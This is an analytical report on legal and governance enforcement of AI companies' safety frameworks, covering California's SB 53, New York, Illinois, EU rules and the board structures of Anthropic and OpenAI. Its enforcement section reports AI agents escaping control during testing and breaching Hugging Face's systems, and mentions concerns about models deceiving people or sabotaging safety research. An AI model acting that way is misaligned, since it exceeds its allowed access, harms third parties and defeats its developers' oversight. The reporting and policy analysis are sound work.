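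As director of OPM, Scott Kupor passed Trump's June order on job protections down to the agencies. In December, as a vice chair of the task force, he also attended the meeting at which six companies agreed to hire auditors.

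## Laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

The White House Accord created no new legal duties. California went further with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. A company still writes its own safety framework, but the state can now sue the company for breaking it.

### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Nothing in the law limits it to companies based in California, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* points out.

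*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The words "comply with" make the framework legally binding, since a duty to publish would only have required the company to post the document.

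The framework need only cover catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control.

According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 requires developers to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but does not require them to meet any particular standard. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because it could be fined for breaking any promise it makes.

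It can also be unclear which document SB 53 covers. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary framework, and a promise that appears only in the voluntary framework may have no force under the law. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so California's attorney general could argue that the voluntary documents also qualify.

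The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company has followed its framework. A company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

### Who can sue

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The law creates no new claim for people injured by a model, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that earlier drafts had stronger liability provisions, which legislators traded away after the technology industry lobbied against them.

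SB 53 lets employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a violation. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate; the law does not list journalists. To get an injunction, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. At trial, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

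C. W. Carr could not get an injunction in 1897 to keep his job at the Chicago post office. A safety tester dismissed today for reporting a skipped test has a much better chance of getting one, but it would protect the tester's job without making the company run the test.

### Skipping a test and deleting a test

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has $600 million in annual revenue. In its framework, Alder promises to run a trial with students before every release to measure how much the model helps them plan the production of a dangerous virus. Alder wants to launch a new model without the trial.

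| What Alder does | Is it a breach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without the trial | Yes | It has not complied with its framework |
| Also announces that it followed the framework | Yes, a second breach | The statement is false, and Alder knows it |
| Releases the model, then deletes the promise | Yes | The framework required the trial at the time of release |
| Deletes the promise, releases the model, and publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days | Probably not | The framework no longer required the trial |
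| Does the same but never publishes the new version | Yes | It has failed to publish a required document |

The fourth row depends on the rule for amendments in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and its justification within 30 days. The law does not require advance notice, public comment or the state's approval, and it sets no standard for a good justification. Alder could apparently change its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and disclose the change four weeks later. The attorney general might reply that the published version remains the framework until Alder replaces it. That argument has some force, because the law requires a company to publish the framework it follows.

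Alder faces other limits. Its framework must describe how Alder updates it, so if it promises that the board will approve every amendment, an amendment by the chief executive alone would be a breach. Alder must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and a careful reader would notice that the trial was missing. Alder can't remove testing from the framework entirely, because the framework must still describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities.

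The Accardi principle similarly requires federal agencies to follow their own regulations until they change them. But the Trump administration needed more than a year to change the 2024 civil-service guarantee, while Alder could change its framework in a day.

Alder might also decide to break the framework and pay the penalty. Its revenue over three weeks is about $35 million. If waiting three weeks for the trial lost Alder a tenth of that, the delay would cost more than three times the maximum penalty for one violation. Penalties for several violations could add up, and Alder would also have to weigh the embarrassment of being sued by the state.

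### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators replaced the original version's "safety and security protocol" with California's "frontier AI framework", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law covers developers that make their models available in New York. It excludes companies that only use or build on someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

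New York's law still differs from California's in two important ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York also created a state office with the power to make detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Depending on how the office uses that power, New York could decide more of what a framework contains.

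Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two laws, and all three emphasize safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. From 2028, SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers. An auditor with access to Alder's records could discover a skipped trial that California might learn about only from a whistleblower.

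The European Union's AI Act sets some of the duties itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If Alder sold its model in Europe, it could delete the student trial from its framework but would still have to evaluate the model by some adequate method.

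Companies can meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes writing and following a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Alder's maximum fine would be at least $18 million.

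### Closer to 1883 or 1912?

The Pendleton Act of 1883 left the president to write the merit rules, while the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912 itself set the grounds and procedure for dismissals.

| Law | Who decides what the safeguards are | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company | 1883 |
| New York RAISE Act | The company, subject to rules from a state office | 1883, but could move toward 1912 |
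| Illinois SB 315 | The company, with an outside audit | 1883 |
| EU AI Act | The law sets basic duties; the company chooses many of the methods | 1912 |

SB 53 prescribes less than the 1883 Act did about what the rules must contain. Congress told the president to provide for competitive examinations, and he needed a reason to make exceptions. California requires a company to explain its approach to thresholds but does not tell it where to set them. However, a company's framework now has more legal force than the president's rule on dismissals had in the 1890s, because California has made it illegal for a company to violate its own framework.

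Illinois's auditors will resemble the old Civil Service Commission when it investigated how officials applied the rules. The comparison with the 1912 Act is also imperfect for the EU, because the Act specified exactly what a department had to give an employee before dismissal, while a phrase like "systemic risk" leaves much more to interpretation.

### Complaints and investigations so far

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent complaint within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, alleging that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. The model had reached the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI also needed protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework. The dispute shows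 that a rule is hard to enforce when the company that wrote it can dispute what it meant.

The attack on Hugging Face that summer exposed a gap in SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most other categories also require severe harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

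This gap concerned only the duty to report. OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 if the way it ran the tests didn't comply with its framework.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

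California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint describes a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of AI agents, which OpenAI learned about only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

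The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the lawsuit targeted something "every major AI lab" faces. This reply does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions, though it may be true.

The case also suggests why SB 53 alone may be too weak for a serious incident. The law provides for penalties against developers, while Bonta is asking for an injunction that could change how OpenAI tests its models.

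*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that under the law the government trusts companies to design their safety practices but can check their claims. It acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its ability to do so. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical, arguing that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, since the company that was attacked raised the alarm itself.

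### Claims under consumer-protection law

States had laws against misleading business practices long before they had AI laws. A state that sues over a false safety claim generally has to show that the company made a statement likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to them. A private plaintiff usually also has to show a personal loss caused by the deception, which is hard for someone who has only been exposed to a greater risk of disaster.

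In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and its other claims include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

A plaintiff may not need to show that an AI company broke a promise. In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-crime law. To stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, the nonprofit cites a 2026 California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly accessed the systems, or caused someone to access them, without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues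 OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

### Claims by investors

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the US securities regulator. If it contains a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, people who bought the shares can sue, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors who sue over a blog post or an interview must also prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it caused them a financial loss.

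Before its November 2026 share sale, Anthropic replaced a milder warning in its filings with an announcement that it had met its automated-research threshold. If it had kept the milder warning after concluding that it had met the threshold, investors could have argued that the filing misled them. But securities law does not require the company to respond safely.

Many of these claims fail because the company's wording is vague. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company's ethics code was misleading because its chief executive had violated it. The court treated the code as aspirational, meaning that it described how people ought to behave and did not guarantee that they would.

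If Alder writes that it "takes biological risks extremely seriously", a court will probably treat that as an opinion that nobody can prove false. A plaintiff can check a specific claim, such as that Alder "tested this model on sixty students before release". Anthropic moved toward the first kind of wording in February 2026, when it replaced its pause clause with goals that it expressly declined to call hard commitments. The change was honest, but it also made a lawsuit over a missed goal much less likely to succeed.

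### Claims under contract

A safety framework on a website is usually not a contract with the people who read it, because they have given nothing in exchange. To sue for breach of contract, a plaintiff has to show an agreement, a broken term and a resulting loss. A large customer could meet the first requirement by writing parts of the framework into its purchase agreement.

Courts sometimes enforce a promise even without a contract if the promise was clear and someone reasonably relied on it and was worse off as a result. Employees who joined Anthropic because of the pause clause might try this argument, but Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, which makes it harder to argue that they could reasonably rely on the clause staying in place.

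When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta that required, among other things, an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In return, Bonta could offer the state approval that OpenAI needed to restructure. Unlike a framework, such an agreement normally can't be changed by one party alone.

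### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing any AI law. The California Attorney General and others opposed the ban, and Congress rejected it that July.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that he wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones". The order could not repeal SB 53. The administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national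 policy that would displace state laws it considered cumbersome.

California's law was still in force in early December 2026, and New York and Illinois were preparing to enforce theirs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also focus on published safety frameworks. Congress could base a national standard on the states' model, which several companies already follow.

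A federal law could strengthen or weaken the frameworks. If Congress overrode the state laws and required only that companies publish a framework, a company that skipped a promised test might no longer face a penalty.

### Amodei's proposals

In November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for leading AI developers with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

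Such a law would be closer to the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 than to the Pendleton Act of 1883. Alder could not delete from its framework a waiting period that Congress had set, and evaluators working inside the company would probably notice if it skipped a test. But Amodei has published only an early outline, and much would depend on who chose the evaluators and how the government decided that training was too risky.

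Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, so expensive rules could protect it from new competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faced a similar suspicion in August, when it called for rules beyond SB 53's reporting requirements.

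The objection is strongest against rules that cost every developer the same amount. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most start-ups, and a waiting period would hold back the leading companies most, because they have much stronger models to use. Anthropic's interest in the law is a good reason to examine each provision closely, but it does not show that the provisions would fail to reduce risk. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, and without a law it can stop.

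## Who can remove a lab's leaders for breaking its framework

A president could dismiss a postmaster who broke the merit rules. California can fine an AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but it cannot dismiss the executive who ordered the breach. Whether anyone can dismiss the head of an AI company depends on how its board and shares are structured.

### A dismissed clerk and a skipped test

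Suppose that in 1898 the postmaster of a mid-sized city dismisses a clerk without written charges. The clerk knows at once and can complain to the postmaster general or the Civil Service Commission. He has little to lose by complaining because he has already lost his job. The commission can investigate and publish its findings, but the president can remove its members if he dislikes what they find. The postmaster general can tell the postmaster to take the clerk back, and the president can dismiss the postmaster. Either official would risk a quarrel with the congressman who got the postmaster his job.

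An 1876 statute also required the Senate's consent to remove postmasters, except the fourth-class postmasters, who ran the smallest offices and were the great majority. A president could get that consent by having the Senate confirm a replacement. The Supreme Court struck down the consent requirement in *Myers v. United States* (1926).

Suppose that Alder, the imaginary developer, has copied Anthropic's governance rules, and its chief executive releases a model without the trial its framework promises. The testers who should have run the trial know it was skipped, as does the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve releases, but nobody outside the company knows. The testers can complain anonymously, but they may still fear for their careers, and any who own shares could lose money if the news gets out.

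Alder's directors can dismiss the chief executive for breaking the framework, but they may not hear of a breach for months. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough before sending it to the board. Anthropic also doesn't have to produce a full risk report for every release.

| | Postmaster dismisses a clerk without charges | Alder's chief executive skips a promised test |
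|---|---|---|
| Who knows first | The clerk | The testers and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can investigate | The commission and the Post Office Department | Executives, or a director if the complaint is about the officer |
| Who can dismiss the offender | The president | The board |
| What they risk by doing so | The support of a congressman and the local party | Staff, investors and the company's lead over its rivals |
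| Who is harmed | The clerk, who knows it | Possibly people outside the company, who do not |

Neither the civil-service rules nor the AI frameworks guarantee a penalty for breaking them. The surveyor general in Boise broke the rule on dismissals. His superiors knew within three weeks, but there is no record that they punished him.

### Breaking a rule from the top

The postmaster's closest equivalent at Alder is a product manager who skips the trial without telling anyone. The chief executive can dismiss that manager without asking a congressman or the Senate, so a safety framework is at least as easy to enforce against ordinary employees as the merit rules were against postmasters. The comparison no longer holds when the chief executive breaks the framework or approves someone else's breach.

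Presidents were not bound by their own rules either. Grant told the Senate that he could change his rules, McKinley exempted thousands of jobs, and Roosevelt rewrote the rule on dismissals twice. Only Congress or voters at the next election could punish them, so a president and a chief executive differ only in degree here.

Who can remove the leaders matters more for AI companies than it did for the civil service, because a safety framework governs a few large decisions a year and top executives usually make them. The merit rules governed thousands of small decisions by officers all over the country, and a president made hardly any of them himself.

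No earlier published work seems to compare safety frameworks with the merit rules. The nearest may be *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares AI companies' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including medical-device regulation and nuclear inspection. Rost's test of accountability requires that someone can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that the same body can impose consequences. The postmaster of 1898 was subject to all three, at least formally.

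Rost finds that the companies' commitments fail all three parts. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, "no external body could object, demand justification, or impose consequences". Since January 2026, California has been able to penalize a company for breaking its framework, though not for amending it.

Rost cannot tell whether the commitments are weak because advanced AI is hard to oversee or because the companies designed them to be voluntary. The merit rules give some support to the second explanation, because the rule on dismissals was hard to enforce even though anyone could understand a dismissal letter.

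### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose some of its directors. The company explained in 2023 that ordinary company law makes directors accountable to stockholders but not to the public. The Trust has five trustees and holds a special class of stock called Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic phased in this power over several years.

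The Trust's directors are meant to hold four of the board's seven seats. If Anthropic's chief executive broke the framework, the trustees could press those four directors to dismiss him, and could replace any who refused. This is the closest thing Anthropic has to the president's power over a postmaster, but it takes two steps because the trustees cannot dismiss an executive themselves. They also cannot block a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus expressly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy.

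The Trust can also lose its board majority through a vacancy. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by early October one of the four board seats filled by the Trust was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie. The trustees would have been wise to fill the empty seat before a contested vote on Amodei's future.

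The trustees' independence depends partly on how they are chosen. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Self-election protects trustees from an angry chief executive, but nobody outside the Trust can easily replace inattentive trustees.

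The trustees also need information, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly. Since 2026 they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could arrive after a model is on sale, but they would give the trustees a second opinion from people who do not work for the chief executive.

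### Who can change the Trust

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways of amending the Trust's terms as they stood that year:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

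Anthropic called the last option a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. The required majority grows over time because the company expected to need experiments less as the stakes rose. As loops points out, the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the exact terms.

The November 2026 share sale changed who the stockholders are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) announced that a single share held by the company's seven co-founders would carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees would receive another class of stock that votes only on "certain limited matters".

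In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the chief executive belongs to one of the two groups that could together overrule the body meant to check him, whereas a postmaster had no vote on the president's power to dismiss him.

Amodei could not do this alone. The founders vote their special share as a group, and if no majority of them agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of the public stockholders, as Popular AI reports. The employees would also have to side with the founders against the Trust. They might refuse if the chief executive had plainly broken the framework, but they might agree if the trustees seemed to be endangering the company.

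### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure is stronger on paper. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's restructuring agreement with OpenAI, sets out the main terms of that control. The nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the company as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only its own board can decide to give up.

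The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds, a power Anthropic's Trust lacks. In matters of safety and security, directors must ignore stockholders' interests and consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

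If OpenAI's chief executive released a model without a promised test, the committee could therefore order the company to withdraw the model or add safeguards, and the nonprofit could replace directors who refused to discipline him. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

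Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has emerged since then in court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He said that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company had not resisted.

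Kolter's testimony comes from a critical report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI. The group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and the committee's members are part-time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the members had heard about the company's escaping models before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee cannot use its power to halt a model if nobody tells it about a problem.

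The agreement with California required that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appears to have met this requirement in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the Anthropic Trust's first five trustees. He can observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

### What the state attorneys general can do

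California's attorney general cannot dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. But OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

The notice gives him time to prepare a lawsuit, but not a veto. A San Francisco court settles disputes under the agreement, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. A clerk in 1898 had no comparable guarantee that his postmaster's superiors would keep their power to dismiss the postmaster.

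Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also secured advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain quoted Attorney General Kathleen Jennings as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if it needed to.

These agreements mainly protect the bodies that could enforce the framework. OpenAI can still change the framework without first telling either attorney general, unless the change reduces the safety committee's authority.

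### The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors pressed for his return. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

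The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and they used it. They lost because the people the company depended on could leave, and a board that kept to its decision might have been left with little to run. Presidents did not face this danger with their subordinates, because a dismissed postmaster could not take the clerks and the mail to a rival post office.

The episode is only indirect evidence about safety frameworks. OpenAI published its first one the following month, so Altman could not have broken it. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. The precise reasons are still in dispute.

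A board might have a better chance of making a chief executive's dismissal last if he had clearly breached the framework. In 2023 OpenAI's directors gave employees little explanation, and "not consistently candid" is hard for an outsider to judge. If Alder's directors could show that the chief executive had promised a trial, skipped it and released the model anyway, more employees might accept the decision. The framework would then work like the written charges that McKinley required, because everyone would have a specific accusation to consider. It would help less if the company's promises were so vague that the chief executive could deny breaking them.

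The failed dismissal also put the board's power at risk. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's restructuring to Altman's removal and return. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the company would have run its own business while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in areas such as health care and education. In the version that the two attorneys general accepted, the nonprofit kept its power over the board.

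### How leaders can make self-restraint believable

If nobody can reliably remove a leader, people have to decide whether to believe the leader's promises. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, examine this problem for presidents in *The Credible Executive* (2007). Voters cannot see a president's motives, and a self-serving president can make the same promises as a well-meaning one. Because voters cannot tell the two apart, they may withhold powers from both that they would gladly give to the well-meaning one.

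Posner and Vermeule argue that a well-meaning president should do things that a self-serving one would lose too much by copying. They suggest steps such as setting up independent commissions, appointing people from the other party, adopting policies that the president's own supporters dislike, making decisions more openly and accepting liability for abuses.

Suppose two AI developers consider letting an outside evaluator block their releases. The careful developer expects to lose one release in twenty, and the careless one expects to lose half. The careful developer can tolerate that loss and the careless one probably can't, so the public can learn something about a company from its willingness to make the offer. The public would learn less from an announcement that the company takes safety seriously, because either developer could make one.

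By this standard, some well-known acts of self-restraint are weaker evidence than they seem. When a departing president extended the merit rules, he mostly gave up his successor's patronage rather than his own. Extending them in his first month would have been better evidence of his motives. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence because the company itself bore the loss.

Anthropic gave up control when it let outsiders choose most of its board. That is evidence of its sincerity, though weaker evidence if the founders and employees can overrule the outsiders. OpenAI's agreement with California is harder to escape, but it is less useful as evidence of sincerity because OpenAI needed the state's cooperation to restructure.

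Posner and Vermeule wanted to help trustworthy presidents win more freedom to act. For an AI company, that could mean persuading governments that it needs less regulation. The company's current leaders might deserve that freedom, but their successors would inherit it.

### Competition between companies

A safety framework applies only to the company that wrote it, so a company that holds back a model may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that does not. The merit system had less of this problem after 1883, because the Pendleton Act applied to whichever party won the presidency.

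Amodei replies that competition can spread good practices too, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in adopting the practice. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect.

Amodei has seen many hiring decisions, but his account is one executive's impression of his own company's influence. The mechanism is also likely to work best for practices that require little sacrifice and that recruits can easily see. A rival can copy a safety report and keep its lead, but it may lose that lead if it pauses for long. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes companies to lower their standards. He adds that his strategy works better for the leading company, although leading speeds up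 the whole field.

### Clerks, employees and the public

The merit rules protected people who knew about them and wanted them enforced. A dismissed clerk had a strong reason to complain, and by 1912 postal workers had unions that could take their case to Congress. AI safety frameworks mostly protect people outside the company, who may never learn that it skipped a test.

Employees can speak up for the frameworks. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Companies compete hard for such people, so their opinions carry weight. But the signers did not demand that their employers keep their frameworks.

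Staff pressure can also work against a rule. In the most powerful case so far, OpenAI's staff protected their chief executive from his board in 2023. The rule on dismissals gave clerks the job security they wanted. AI employees may want their company to be careful, but many also own shares in it, which could lose value if a release is delayed.

### Successors, sales and lawsuits

Presidents leave office after a fixed term, and an opponent often succeeds them. This helped the merit rules, because departing presidents extended them to protect their own appointees. An AI company's founders may stay for decades and have no similar reason to restrict their successors. A company can also merge, sell itself or reorganize, none of which a president could do with the executive branch.

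Anthropic's board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the company's founders have left and their special voting share is gone, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer could not then replace all the directors at once. Directors would also have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose even if somebody else acquired the Trust's stock. These measures protect the company's mission better than its framework, since a new board could keep the mission and rewrite the framework.

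OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that, after the sale, the nonprofit will keep its power over the board and the safety committee will keep its contractual rights. If the nonprofit agreed to give up its right to appoint directors, California's attorney general would get three weeks' notice.

AI companies are also much more exposed to lawsuits than presidents were. A court can fine a company or order it to change its behavior, which no court did to a president over the merit rules. But the executives who broke the framework would normally keep their jobs unless the board removed them.

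Lawsuits can still help a board, or the public, find out what happened. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's case against Altman revealed that the safety committee had twice asked to delay models.
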